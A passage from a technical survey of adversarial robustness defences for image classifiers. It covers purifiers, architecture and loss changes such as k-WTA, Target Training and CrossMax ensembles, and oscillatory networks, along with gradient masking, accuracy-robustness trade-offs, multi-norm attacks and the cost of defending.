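Other attacks abandon the ℓ∞ limit. DiffBreak makes smooth, natural-looking changes that a denoiser tends to leave in place. In tests reported by *TARO* (2026), it reduced the accuracy of both one-step denoising and a newer version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. This result can't be compared directly with 46.84%, because the changes follow a measure of visual similarity and may exceed 8/255, but it weakens the claim that purification protects against unforeseen attacks. *TARO*'s own purifier did much better in the same tests, including on examples transferred from DiffPure, but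 so far the evidence comes from its designers.

### Other defences that adapt at test time

Purifiers are one kind of adaptive test-time defence, which does extra work on each incoming image to undo a possible attack. Croce, Gowal and colleagues studied how to test these defences in a 2022 paper. Lee and Kim cite it as showing that the test has to find the worst possible change to each image. They largely follow its recommendations in advising attackers to backpropagate through the whole defence if memory allows, to use a surrogate if it doesn't, and to prefer PGD with EOT to AutoAttack.

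The same problem affects test-time defences that don't use diffusion. Adjoint gradients made Stable Neural ODE, whose gain on RobustBench disappeared under transferred examples, look more robust than it was. In Lee and Kim's test, the underlying network had 53.69% robust accuracy. With the defence added, accuracy was 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but 49.28% when it used direct backpropagation, which is lower than without the defence.

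Purification can also make an adversarially trained classifier less robust. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure and adversarial training worked better together than apart, but Lee and Kim found the reverse with stronger attacks. One adversarially trained model had 69.0% robust accuracy alone, 58.2% behind a purifier with 100 noise steps and 53.0% behind one with 200. For a model trained with TRADES, the figures were 55.3%, 54.0% and 51.5%.

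### A purifier trained on label-free attacks

Unlike DiffPure, the purifier in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* does train on adversarial examples. The label-free attack and the training both use the internal features of a fixed network called VGG:

1. Add random noise to a clean photograph, then take gradient steps that move its VGG features as far as possible from those of the clean photograph, within the budget.
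2. Run the altered photograph through the purifier.
3. Update the purifier so that its output matches the clean photograph, both in VGG features and pixel by pixel.
4. Train a critic network to tell purified photographs from clean ones, and train the purifier to fool it, which restores fine texture.

The training photographs have no labels, but VGG had learned to classify ImageNet from labelled images. The purifier cleans an image in one pass, so it is much faster than a diffusion model. It can also protect systems that detect or outline objects, because its training does not depend on a set of classes.

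A purifier trained only to remove Gaussian noise, without adversarial examples, did little against strong transferred attacks. With the full method, which trains on adversarial examples, the strongest transfer attack in the main test succeeded on 31.9% of ImageNet images at a budget of 16/255, compared with 74.5% to 84.9% for seven older input-cleaning defences. All the defences were tested with the same classifier, which was already adversarially trained.

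The adaptive attack was weaker than the ones DiffPure later faced. The attacker knew the training data and method but didn't have the purifier. They trained a substitute purifier, put it in front of a different classifier, used BPDA to attack the pair for 10 steps and transferred the resulting images to the protected classifier. These fooled it on at most 18.8% of images, compared with 47.7% for a similar transfer attack when there was no purifier.

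These results support a claim about transfer attacks but provide little evidence about white-box robustness. The purifier is an ordinary network with usable gradients, so an attacker who had its weights could backpropagate through it and the classifier together, without BPDA or a substitute. The main experiments didn't include this attack, although it is simpler than the one they did include.

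## Architectures and losses reported to be robust without adversarial examples

Some defences change only the network's architecture or its loss, without running an attack in training, purifying inputs or certifying robustness. Papers on several of them report robust accuracy that would rival that of adversarial training, but the defences below that other researchers have attacked lost most or all of it.

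### Five defences at the bottom of the leaderboard

The five lowest-ranked defences on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, just above an undefended network, all propose a new loss or architecture:

- Jacobian adversarially regularised networks (JARN) train the model's input gradients to look like images.
- Restricting the hidden space means adding a loss that keeps each class's internal features away from those of other classes.
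- Clustering training (ClusTR) makes the features form clusters that match the classes.
- Manifold regularisation penalises predictions that change between nearby inputs.
- k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) replaces the activation function with one that keeps the k largest signals in a layer and sets the rest to zero.

ClusTR has 91.03% clean accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack, while manifold regularisation has 90.84% and 1.35%. For the other three defences, Croce and Hein published the accuracy under each of AutoAttack's component attacks separately, alongside the figure from the defence's own paper. The table also includes a fourth model they tested, which was trained with a different loss instead of cross-entropy.

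| Defence | Clean | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JARN | 93.79% | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Restricted hidden space | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
| New loss | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-WTA | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

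APGD with cross-entropy, the attack most similar to ordinary PGD, removed most of the accuracy reported for JARN and the restricted hidden space, so the original tests probably used too weak a version of a standard method. The same attack barely worked on the model trained with the new loss, but attacking with the DLR loss fooled that model on every image. The model was not trained with cross-entropy, so its scores may be on a scale that makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

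k-WTA is harder to attack because its output jumps. Take a layer with two signals, a = 0.50 and b = 0.49, that keeps only the larger one. Let the score be 0.6 − a if a survives and 0.6 − 2b if b does, with "dog" for a positive score and "cat" for a negative one. At the start, a survives and the score is 0.10. The gradient for b is zero, and the gradient for a favours raising it. With a budget of 0.03, a gradient attack moves a to 0.53, where the score is still 0.07. Raising b to 0.52 instead would make b the survivor and drop the score to −0.44.

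An attack that tries random changes can find such a jump by chance. Square Attack reduced k-WTA's accuracy to 20.44% with 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein reduced it to 8.0% on 500 images with 10,000 queries and 10 restarts, and using 30 restarts reduced it to 7.40%, the leaderboard's best known figure.

RobustBench does not record whether a model was trained on adversarial examples, so its list alone is not enough to tell which of these defences belong in this family. This hardly matters for the four with less than 2% robust accuracy, since they have almost no robustness to explain, but it does matter for k-WTA. The version that Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0.16% had been adversarially trained, so the leaderboard model's 7.40% robust accuracy is poor evidence that the activation function itself helps.

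The new loss allows a cleaner comparison, because Croce and Hein tested it with and without adversarial training. One model kept 43.48% accuracy and the other 0.00%. The first is presumably the adversarially trained one, and it did about as well as Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model, which used the ordinary loss and kept 44.04%.

Well-separated features may not make a model robust. If training doubles the distance between the "dog" and "cat" clusters by doubling every feature, any change to the image also moves the features twice as far, so an attacker needs the same change as before. A loss computed only on clean images can reward the larger distance without limiting how far the features move when the image changes.

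### Target Training

Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, tried to make attacks stop before they do harm. The method gives a ten-class network 20 outputs, two per class. Every training batch contains each of its images twice, once with its true label i and once with label i + 10. At test time, a final layer adds the two probabilities for each class.

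Suppose the network gives a dog photograph a probability of 0.49 for "dog", 0.48 for the copy of "dog" and 0.02 for "cat". An attack that looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the top output stops once the copy's probability exceeds the original's, which takes almost no change. The final layer adds the two probabilities, gets about 0.97 and still outputs "dog". The attack therefore fails without having searched for a change that would produce "cat".

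These are the CIFAR-10 results for one small network, which had 84.3% clean accuracy without a defence:

| Attack | Target Training | Adversarial training | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 84.8% | 22.8% | 8.5% |
| DeepFool | 86.6% | 24.0% | 8.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ | 21.3% | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7.1% | 76.2% | 10.9% |

The 84.8% isn't a robust accuracy in the usual sense. Without a fixed budget, a minimum-change attack that works properly should eventually fool any model, so high accuracy means that the attack stopped in the wrong place. Lindqvist also reports that giving the ℓ2 attack ten times as many iterations raised accuracy slightly, from 84.76% to 84.88%. The paper counts this in the defence's favour, but the lack of improvement from a longer search suggests that the attack was optimising the wrong objective.

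The paper's adaptive attack has the same flaw. It drops the final layer and attacks the 20 outputs directly, where the duplicate labels mislead an attacker. PGD left 76.3% accuracy in this test, compared with 7.1% in the ordinary test, and the ℓ∞ Carlini-Wagner attack left 84.2%, compared with 21.3%. The ℓ2 attack gave almost identical results in both tests, so I suspect that the software attacked the 20 outputs both times. A proper adaptive attack would target the summed probabilities and continue until the prediction based on them changed.

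Target Training does use adversarial examples against PGD and other attacks that don't minimise the change to the image. They replace the duplicate images in the batch and get the extra labels. Accuracy under PGD was still only 7.1%, lower than for the same network with no defence. Lindqvist attributes this to the network's small size.

The 76.2% accuracy reported for adversarial training is also doubtful. PGD examples made on the undefended network reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 10.0%, so the direct attack on it must have failed to find most of the adversarial examples. The table therefore can't be used to compare the two defences.

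### Ensemble everything everywhere

A more ambitious design comes from Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. It works as follows:

1. Shrink the image to widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and enlarge each copy again. Add random noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour, then stack the four copies into one input with 12 channels.
2. Take a ResNet-152 that has already learned ImageNet and fine-tune it on these stacks at a very low learning rate, with no attack.
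3. Train a separate linear classifier on the features of each layer.
4. Combine the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax.

The third step relies on the observation that when an attack made an ordinary network's final layer classify a dog as a car, classifiers attached to most of the earlier layers still classified it as a dog. An ordinary average of the layers' scores would not reliably preserve this correct majority, because one extreme score can outweigh the rest.

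CrossMax subtracts each predictor's highest score from all its scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the predictors. It finally takes the median for each class, or the third-highest value when the predictors are layers of one network. This example uses the median, and the attacker has fooled predictor 3:

| Predictor | Dog | Cat | Dog, adjusted | Cat, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
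| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Combined | 1.67 (mean) | 4 (mean) | 0 (median) | −1 (median) |

The mean gives "cat" and CrossMax gives "dog". To win, the attacker now has to fool a second predictor.

But the rule also hides information from a gradient attack. In the example, the combined "cat" score depends only on predictor 2, and the combined "dog" score stays at zero under any small change. The gradient therefore reflects only one of the three predictors, and which one can change abruptly as the image changes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan present this "cat-and-mouse-like setup" as an advantage. It makes the attacker's search harder whether or not it removes any adversarial examples.

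They tested the model with AutoAttack-rand, the version of AutoAttack for random models. It averages gradients over random draws but runs only the two APGD attacks, with an untargeted DLR loss. Their best model, which combines three such networks, kept 71.88% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100. The best adversarially trained model at the time had 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from only 128 images, so its standard error is about four points.

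The same results include lower accuracies for the individual attacks, which on CIFAR-100 were 40.63% for APGD with cross-entropy and 37.32% for APGD with DLR. The headline figure is probably higher because the attacked images were classified again with fresh noise, and the model got some of them right the second time. It would get fewer right if the attacker made each image fool the model across many random draws of the noise.

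Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, tested the multi-resolution self-ensemble defence with attacks adapted to it. Their first version reported accuracy close to zero, but their code ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and mistakenly measured each round's budget of 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reran the code and measured changes of 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds, the changes could reach 160/255. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues acknowledged the error in December 2024 and corrected their paper.

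| Dataset | Before the adaptive attack | After it, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% |

Each corrected result comes from 100 images, so its standard error is three to four percentage points. Fort objects that the attack targeted a weaker demonstration model. He reports, as a preliminary result, that a stronger model kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under his own attack, which stayed within 8/255. Even this higher figure is less than half of the 48% first reported. Testers can guard against such errors with little computation by measuring the distance from every finished adversarial example to the original image.

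Fort's other reply is that some successful attacks change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, and most people agreed with the model that a house was a road and the sea was a mountain. Bartoldson and colleagues found similar cases on CIFAR-10, so this does happen for some images. But two examples don't show how often it happens here, and it would have to be very common to explain a fall from 48% to 14%.

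Fort and Lakshminarayanan also proposed that a model will be robust if its adversarial examples look meaningful to people. Changes that raise their model's score for a class tend to resemble that class. JARN also trains a model to have gradients that look like images. Both defences failed, so such images seem to be weak evidence of robustness.

### Oscillatory Predictive Learning

The most recent method, from September 2026, also has the highest claimed robustness. Habibi and colleagues combine an unusual network with label-free training and call the result Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL).

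The network uses artificial Kuramoto oscillatory neurons (AKOrN). Ordinary units hold a single number, but each of these holds a list of N numbers with a total length of 1. With N = 2, it is a point on a circle, so its state is just an angle. The network updates every oscillator x in small steps:

x ← normalise( x + Ωx + Proj(y + Σ Jⱼxⱼ) )

Here Ω is a learned rotation, y is a pull that depends on the image, and the sum adds the pulls of neighbouring oscillators xⱼ, weighted by learned strengths Jⱼ. Proj keeps only the part of these pulls that changes the direction of x, and normalising rescales x to length 1.

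A small example shows why this might help. Suppose an oscillator and its two neighbours all point at 10°, and an attack moves the oscillator to 40°. If we ignore the rotation and the image's pull, keep the neighbours fixed, and give each a pull of strength 0.25, the oscillator moves back to 26° after one step, 18° after two and 14° after three. The real network also takes three steps in each of its three blocks. But the example doesn't guarantee robustness, because an attacker can disturb the neighbours too, and the learned strengths don't have to draw oscillators together.

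Training has two stages, and neither uses adversarial examples. For the first 400 epochs, X-PhiNet makes altered views of each unlabelled image and trains the network to predict the representation of one view from another. Ordinary training with labels follows for another 400 epochs. The model's oscillators start in random positions each time it classifies an image, so the main test was AutoAttack-rand with 20 random draws per attack step.

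The table gives the ablation on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and, where Habibi and colleagues report it, accuracy on PGD examples transferred from a ResNet-50.

| Model | Clean | AutoAttack-rand | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% | |
| ResNet-50 with X-PhiNet | 82.04% | 0.17% | |
| AKOrN alone | 84.99% | 64.98% | 67.05% |
| OPL, N = 2 | 86.81% | 76.63% | 70.59% |
| OPL, N = 4 | 92.06% | 0.03% | |

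The oscillators appear to provide most of the robustness and the pre-training appears to add 11.65 points, although it seems to do nothing for an ordinary network. The 76.63% is an average over five training runs (standard deviation 0.76 points) and is higher than the AutoAttack accuracy of any adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model discussed so far. On CIFAR-100, OPL kept 50.44%.

The transferred examples undermine this reading. They reduced OPL's accuracy to 70.59%, six points below the white-box result, so the white-box attack missed adversarial examples that could be found using a different network. OPL's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.59%, and probably lower, because the two attacks are unlikely to fool exactly the same images. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was also lower on transferred examples (78.52%) than under PGD (82.11%).

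On AKOrN alone, the white-box attack is stronger than the transferred one, as expected. Pre-training raised accuracy by 11.65 points under the white-box attack but by only 3.54 points under the transferred one. Much of the apparent benefit of pre-training could therefore come from making gradients less useful to the attacker.

Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack may lower their figure, and they report two checks that OPL passes. Lengthening PGD from 10 to 100 steps reduced accuracy only from 79.80% to 76.10%, and Square Attack was weaker than the white-box attacks, leaving accuracy at 81.81%. Neither check outweighs the transfer result, because longer runs and black-box searches can both miss masking in a random model. Masking can also occur even though every operation in the network is differentiable, as *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024)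 describes severe gradient masking in fully differentiable models.

At N = 4, clean accuracy rises by five points, but robust accuracy falls from 76.63% to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that oscillators on a circle have to align with their neighbours, and that extra dimensions let an attacker move them without disturbing this alignment. Alternatively, both versions may have plenty of adversarial examples, with gradient-based attacks finding them only when N = 4. The published tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

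Two further runs with the same listed settings as each other, including N = 2, add to the doubt. One kept 75.85% under attack and the other 30.13%. The less robust run had slightly higher clean accuracy, 89.61% against 87.91%. Either the training sometimes fails to produce a robust model, or the attack sometimes fails to find adversarial examples.

### Tests that could settle the matter

Habibi and colleagues also trained a version whose oscillators start from fixed positions. It had 85.25% clean and 76.81% robust accuracy, so randomness does not seem essential to the result. Removing the randomness also allows a much better test, the standard AutoAttack, which includes the targeted DLR attack and Square Attack at full strength.

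The run with 30.13% would be a good source of transferred examples, because gradient attacks evidently work on it and it shares its architecture and training with the runs that appear robust. If its examples also fool those runs, the high figures are wrong. It would also help to attack the N = 4 model, which has almost no white-box robustness, with examples from the ResNet-50. If that model also keeps about 70%, surviving this transfer attack is very weak evidence that OPL improves robustness.

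The usual check with larger budgets would also help. If OPL still kept close to 70% after these checks, it would be within about four points of the leaderboard's best model, with 1/358 of the training computation by Habibi and colleagues' estimate. So far, the evidence for OPL's robustness comes from its designers' own tests.

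## Comparing the costs and choosing a defence

The table below compares representative methods from the three families. It leaves out Oscillatory Predictive Learning because transferred examples have shown that its headline figure is too high. A training pass here means one forward and one backward pass.

| Method | True labels | Attack in training | Extra images | Training passes per batch | Work per test image | Clean | Robust or certified | Strongest test |
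|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | | | | | | | | |
| TRADES, ResNet-18 | All | Yes | None | About 12 | 1 pass | 83.7% | 47.6% | AutoAttack |
| Adversarial training, WideResNet-94-16 | All | Yes | 300 million generated | 11 | 1 pass | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |
| Robust self-training, WideResNet-28-10 | 50,000 | Yes | 500,000 unlabelled | About 12 | 1 pass | 89.7% | 59.5% | AutoAttack |
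| DeACL, ResNet-18 | For the final layer | Yes | None | 1.4 times TRADES in total | 1 pass | 80.1% | 48.2% | AutoAttack |
| Curvature penalty (CURE) | All | No | None | 20 epochs of fine-tuning | 1 pass | 83.1% | 38.5% | AutoAttack |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-28-10 | For the classifier | No | None | 1, plus a diffusion model | About 100 denoising steps | 89.0% | 46.8% | 200-step PGD with EOT |
| CROWN-IBP | All | No | None | 2 or more, rising with the number of classes | About 2 passes | 46.0% | 33.1% | Certificate |
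| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | | | | | | | | |
| 3-step adversarial training, Swin | All | Yes | None | 4 | 1 pass | 77.2% | 56.1% | AutoAttack |
| Gradient penalty, Swin | All | No | None | 2.5 | 1 pass | 77.8% | 51.6% | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | | | | | | | | |
| LipNeXt | All | No | Generated | 1 | 1 pass | 92.7% | 81.7% | Certificate |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 0.5 | | | | | | | | |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | For the classifier | No | For the classifier | None, with ready-made networks | 10,000 noisy copies | 82.8% | 71.1% | Certificate |

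Rows with different datasets or budgets can't be compared. LipNeXt's 81.7% isn't necessarily the best result in the table, because an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can be twelve times as long as the longest change its certificate covers.

Only two pairs of rows give a fair comparison of methods. TRADES and DeACL use the same network, images and attack, and their robust accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. The two Swin models, from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, differ only in their training method. The other CIFAR-10 rows differ in network size and number of images as well as method. CROWN-IBP's 33.1% is a lower bound, unlike the other CIFAR-10 figures.

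### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually compare them with one another, so they don't show how much accuracy the models lose relative to ordinary training. In July 2026 Bunzel calculated this loss for 186 models on four RobustBench lists, using several ordinary accuracies as references. Some come from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. They include the best accuracy on each dataset, the median, and the best up to the year of the robust model. Another reference is the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture, or a similar one if nobody has published a figure for the same one. The table gives the mean loss in percentage points.

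| List | Against the best | Against the median | Against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The matched architectures give the most useful comparison, but 94 of the 184 matches are proxies, and some of the CIFAR-100 proxies appear to be wrong. Bunzel lists a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy as 20.21 points below its reference, which implies a reference of 95.34%. That figure is used elsewhere for a WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, but an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The largest listed loss, 34.48 points, is consistent with the same mistaken reference. The true average loss on CIFAR-100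 is therefore probably closer to 14 points than to 17.5.

Exact matches don't fully isolate the effect of adversarial training either. Some robust models were trained on extra images that their reference models weren't, and training recipes differ. Bunzel's reference accuracy for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 is 96.0%, while the undefended WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has an accuracy of 94.78%. The lists also include a few models that weren't trained on adversarial examples, such as CROWN-IBP.

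### Why robustness costs accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether this loss is inevitable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task where it is inevitable. The task has two classes, which we can call "dog" and "cat". Each example has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which points to the right class 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each equal to a small number η for one class and −η for the other, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

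With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the average of the weak features is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so it gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 2η, which makes a dog's weak features look exactly like a cat's but barely changes the strong feature.

Some inputs have a strong feature that points to "dog" and weak features that point to "cat". The 5% of cats with a misleading strong feature are naturally like this. An attacker can make 95% of dogs look the same, and no classifier can tell these dogs from those cats. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can answer "dog" on at most a fifth of these inputs, since 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. It therefore gets at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of attacked dogs right. The other 5% of dogs don't raise this limit, because they look like typical cats after the attack.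 A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. More data can't remove this conflict between clean accuracy and robustness, unlike in the example by Schmidt and colleagues.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. In its two-feature version, the attacker moves the second feature from 3 to −3 when the first already points to the wrong class. By my calculation, the result is about 600 million times more likely to come from the other class, so the classifier should change its answer.

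Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images don't overlap in this way. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 between two training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image, both about seven times the usual budget of 0.031. On SVHN, the smallest distance between training images was 0.094 after they removed three faulty examples.

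If every two classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that no change smaller than r can fool. It measures the distance from the input to each whole class and picks the nearest. For example, an unaltered image of a dog is at distance 0 from the dog class and at least 2r from the cat class. After a change smaller than r, the image is still less than r from the dog class and more than r from the cat class, so the classifier still answers "dog". The proof doesn't cover the example by Tsipras and colleagues, because the noise in that example has no limit and the classes therefore overlap.

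But the proof assumes that the classifier has access to every possible image in each class, and the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. A cat image outside CIFAR-10 could lie much closer to a dog image than any cat image in the dataset does. In human tests by Bartoldson and colleagues, some changes of 8/255 made people name a different class, which suggests that this happens.

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to current training methods. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had 99.8% clean accuracy on the training images and 83.5% on the test images, and under attack the gap was 50 points. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% under 10-step PGD without lowering clean accuracy. Robust accuracy of over 90% on the training images suggests robust overfitting, so early stopping might have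 brought some of the same gain. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise finds that robust classifiers fit their training data well but fail to generalise. The results with generated images support this view, because those images raised both clean and robust accuracy. I think most of the measured loss comes from too little data and imperfect training, and a smaller part from images whose class really changes within the budget.

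A newer theory concerns all the inputs that a network accepts as a class, including those that people would not recognise as anything. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. They then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images vary in. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is 3 if the variation is spread equally over three directions and close to 1 if one direction dominates.

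The set of images that an undefended CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while the set of natural images of one class had about 10. A set that spreads in nearly every direction fills much of the space of images, so every dog image is close to one that the network classifies as a cat. Volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, hence the term "exponential misalignment". Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust network's set had about 250. A few images sampled from the more robust networks' sets looked like real horses or dogs, whereas those from the undefended network's set looked like noise.

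The method itself produces part of the correlation. A fragile network classifies random noise as a "cat" after a tiny change, so the samples stay close to noise, which varies in every direction. A robust network requires a longer search, which moves the samples further from their starting points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reducing the number of dimensions would make a network robust. It also concerns fragility, so it doesn't explain why robust training lowers clean accuracy.

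### Attacks outside the training norm

A model's robust accuracy is measured against one norm, but an attacker may choose another. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the numbers in the image, so a limit on it still allows large changes to a few pixels. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, each against one norm, and tested each model against three. The last column counts only images that the model classifies correctly under all three attacks.

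| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ1 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| ℓ2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| ℓ1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| MAX, the worst of the three for each image | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| E-AT, ℓ∞ or ℓ1 for each batch | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks, as most of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard does, gives useful ℓ2 robustness but almost no ℓ1 robustness. The task constructed by Tsipras and colleagues shows why ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness can conflict. An ℓ1 budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but is far too small to overturn 10,000 weak ones, while the ℓ∞ attack can overturn all the weak features but hardly moves the strong one. A classifier that resists one attack therefore has to rely on the features that the other can overturn.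 Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that no classifier for this task can do better than guessing when its accuracy is averaged over the two attacks.

The MAX row shows that the problem is less severe on real images. But MAX takes nearly three times as long as ordinary adversarial training, because it runs three attacks for each image. E-AT runs only one. It leaves out ℓ2 because a linear classifier that resists the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks also resists every weighted average of their changes, including all ℓ2 changes up to 0.62. Croce and Hein found that this holds approximately for deep networks too.

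Existing models can gain this protection with little extra training. Three epochs of E-AT on an ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-70-16 raised its accuracy against all three norms from 8.1% to 51.2%, while ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. Accuracy is still low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which combines several specialised networks, reports 18.2% against all three norms on CIFAR-100.

Attacks that no norm describes are even harder to defend against. Croce and Hein tested eight of them, including patches, elastic distortions and fog placed to mislead the model. The ℓ∞-trained model classified only 2.0% of images correctly under all eight, and the E-AT model 15.9%. Against the fog, the undefended model was more accurate (47.3%) than the ℓ∞-trained one (36.0%). *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) also found that robustness to one kind of change can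 reduce robustness to another, notably after training on elastic distortions. According to *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), training on norm-limited attacks usually helps against changes such as weather effects, but training on those changes tends to reduce robustness to norm-limited attacks.

An average over attacks can hide these failures. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) therefore ranks defences by both average and worst-case results over nine attack types at 20 strengths. Talluri (2026) notes in *Auto-ART* that the 16 models tested in *MultiRobustBench* did worse than random guessing in the worst case.

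### How many attacks justify a defence

Suppose that an attacker alters a share p of all inputs. An undefended model with clean accuracy a and no robust accuracy gets a(1 − p) of all inputs right. A defended model with clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r gets c(1 − p) + rp. The defended model is ahead once p exceeds

(a − c) / (a − c + r)

The undefended CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is 94.78% accurate on clean inputs. The leading adversarially trained model is 1.10 percentage points less accurate on clean inputs but 73.71 points more accurate on adversarial ones. It therefore has the higher overall accuracy when the share of adversarial inputs exceeds 1.10/(1.10 + 73.71), or about 1.5%.

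| Defended model | Clean | Robust | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 1.5% |
| Robust self-training | 89.69% | 59.53% | 7.9% |
| Mądry and colleagues' model from 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 14.8% |
| CROWN-IBP | 44.73% | 32.24% | 60.8% |

The break-even share depends much more on the choice of undefended model than on the exact robust accuracy. If a better attack lowered the leading model's robust accuracy to 60%, the share would rise only to 1.8%. If the undefended model were Bunzel's best ordinary model, with 99.5% clean accuracy, the share would be 7.3%.

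The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If a successful attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the break-even point in the first row falls to 0.15%. The calculation also assumes that attackers stay within the ℓ∞ budget. Against an attacker who can use any of the three norms, Croce and Hein's ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 breaks even at 63% and the MAX version at 25%.

Yang and colleagues point out that most systems receive very few attacked inputs, so a designer may reasonably prefer the ordinary model. But the proportion of attacked inputs, p, can change. An attacker who discovers that attacks work may send more of them, and may aim at the inputs that matter most.

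The formula also helps to choose between two defences. MixedNUTS combines the outputs of an accurate ordinary classifier and a robust one without further training. On CIFAR-10 it has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, so the leading adversarially trained model is more accurate overall only if attackers alter more than 27% of inputs. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists MixedNUTS at 83.08% and 41.80%, and the most robust model at 75.22% and 42.66%, which raises the threshold to about 90%. However, MixedNUTS has to run two large networks for every image.

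### Four cases

With plenty of labels and computing power, adversarial training is the obvious choice. Starting from published robust weights makes sense where they suit the task, because training a leading model from scratch takes a great deal of computation. Adding generated images is worth trying before moving to a bigger network, and checkpoints should be chosen by robust accuracy on held-out images. If attackers aren't confined to ℓ∞ changes, a few epochs of E-AT require little extra computation. If attackers will alter only a small share of inputs, combining the robust model with an ordinary classifier recovers clean accuracy. On ImageNet with a smooth activation function, a gradient penalty is a reasonable way to save computation when defending against perturbations of up to 1/255 or 2/255.

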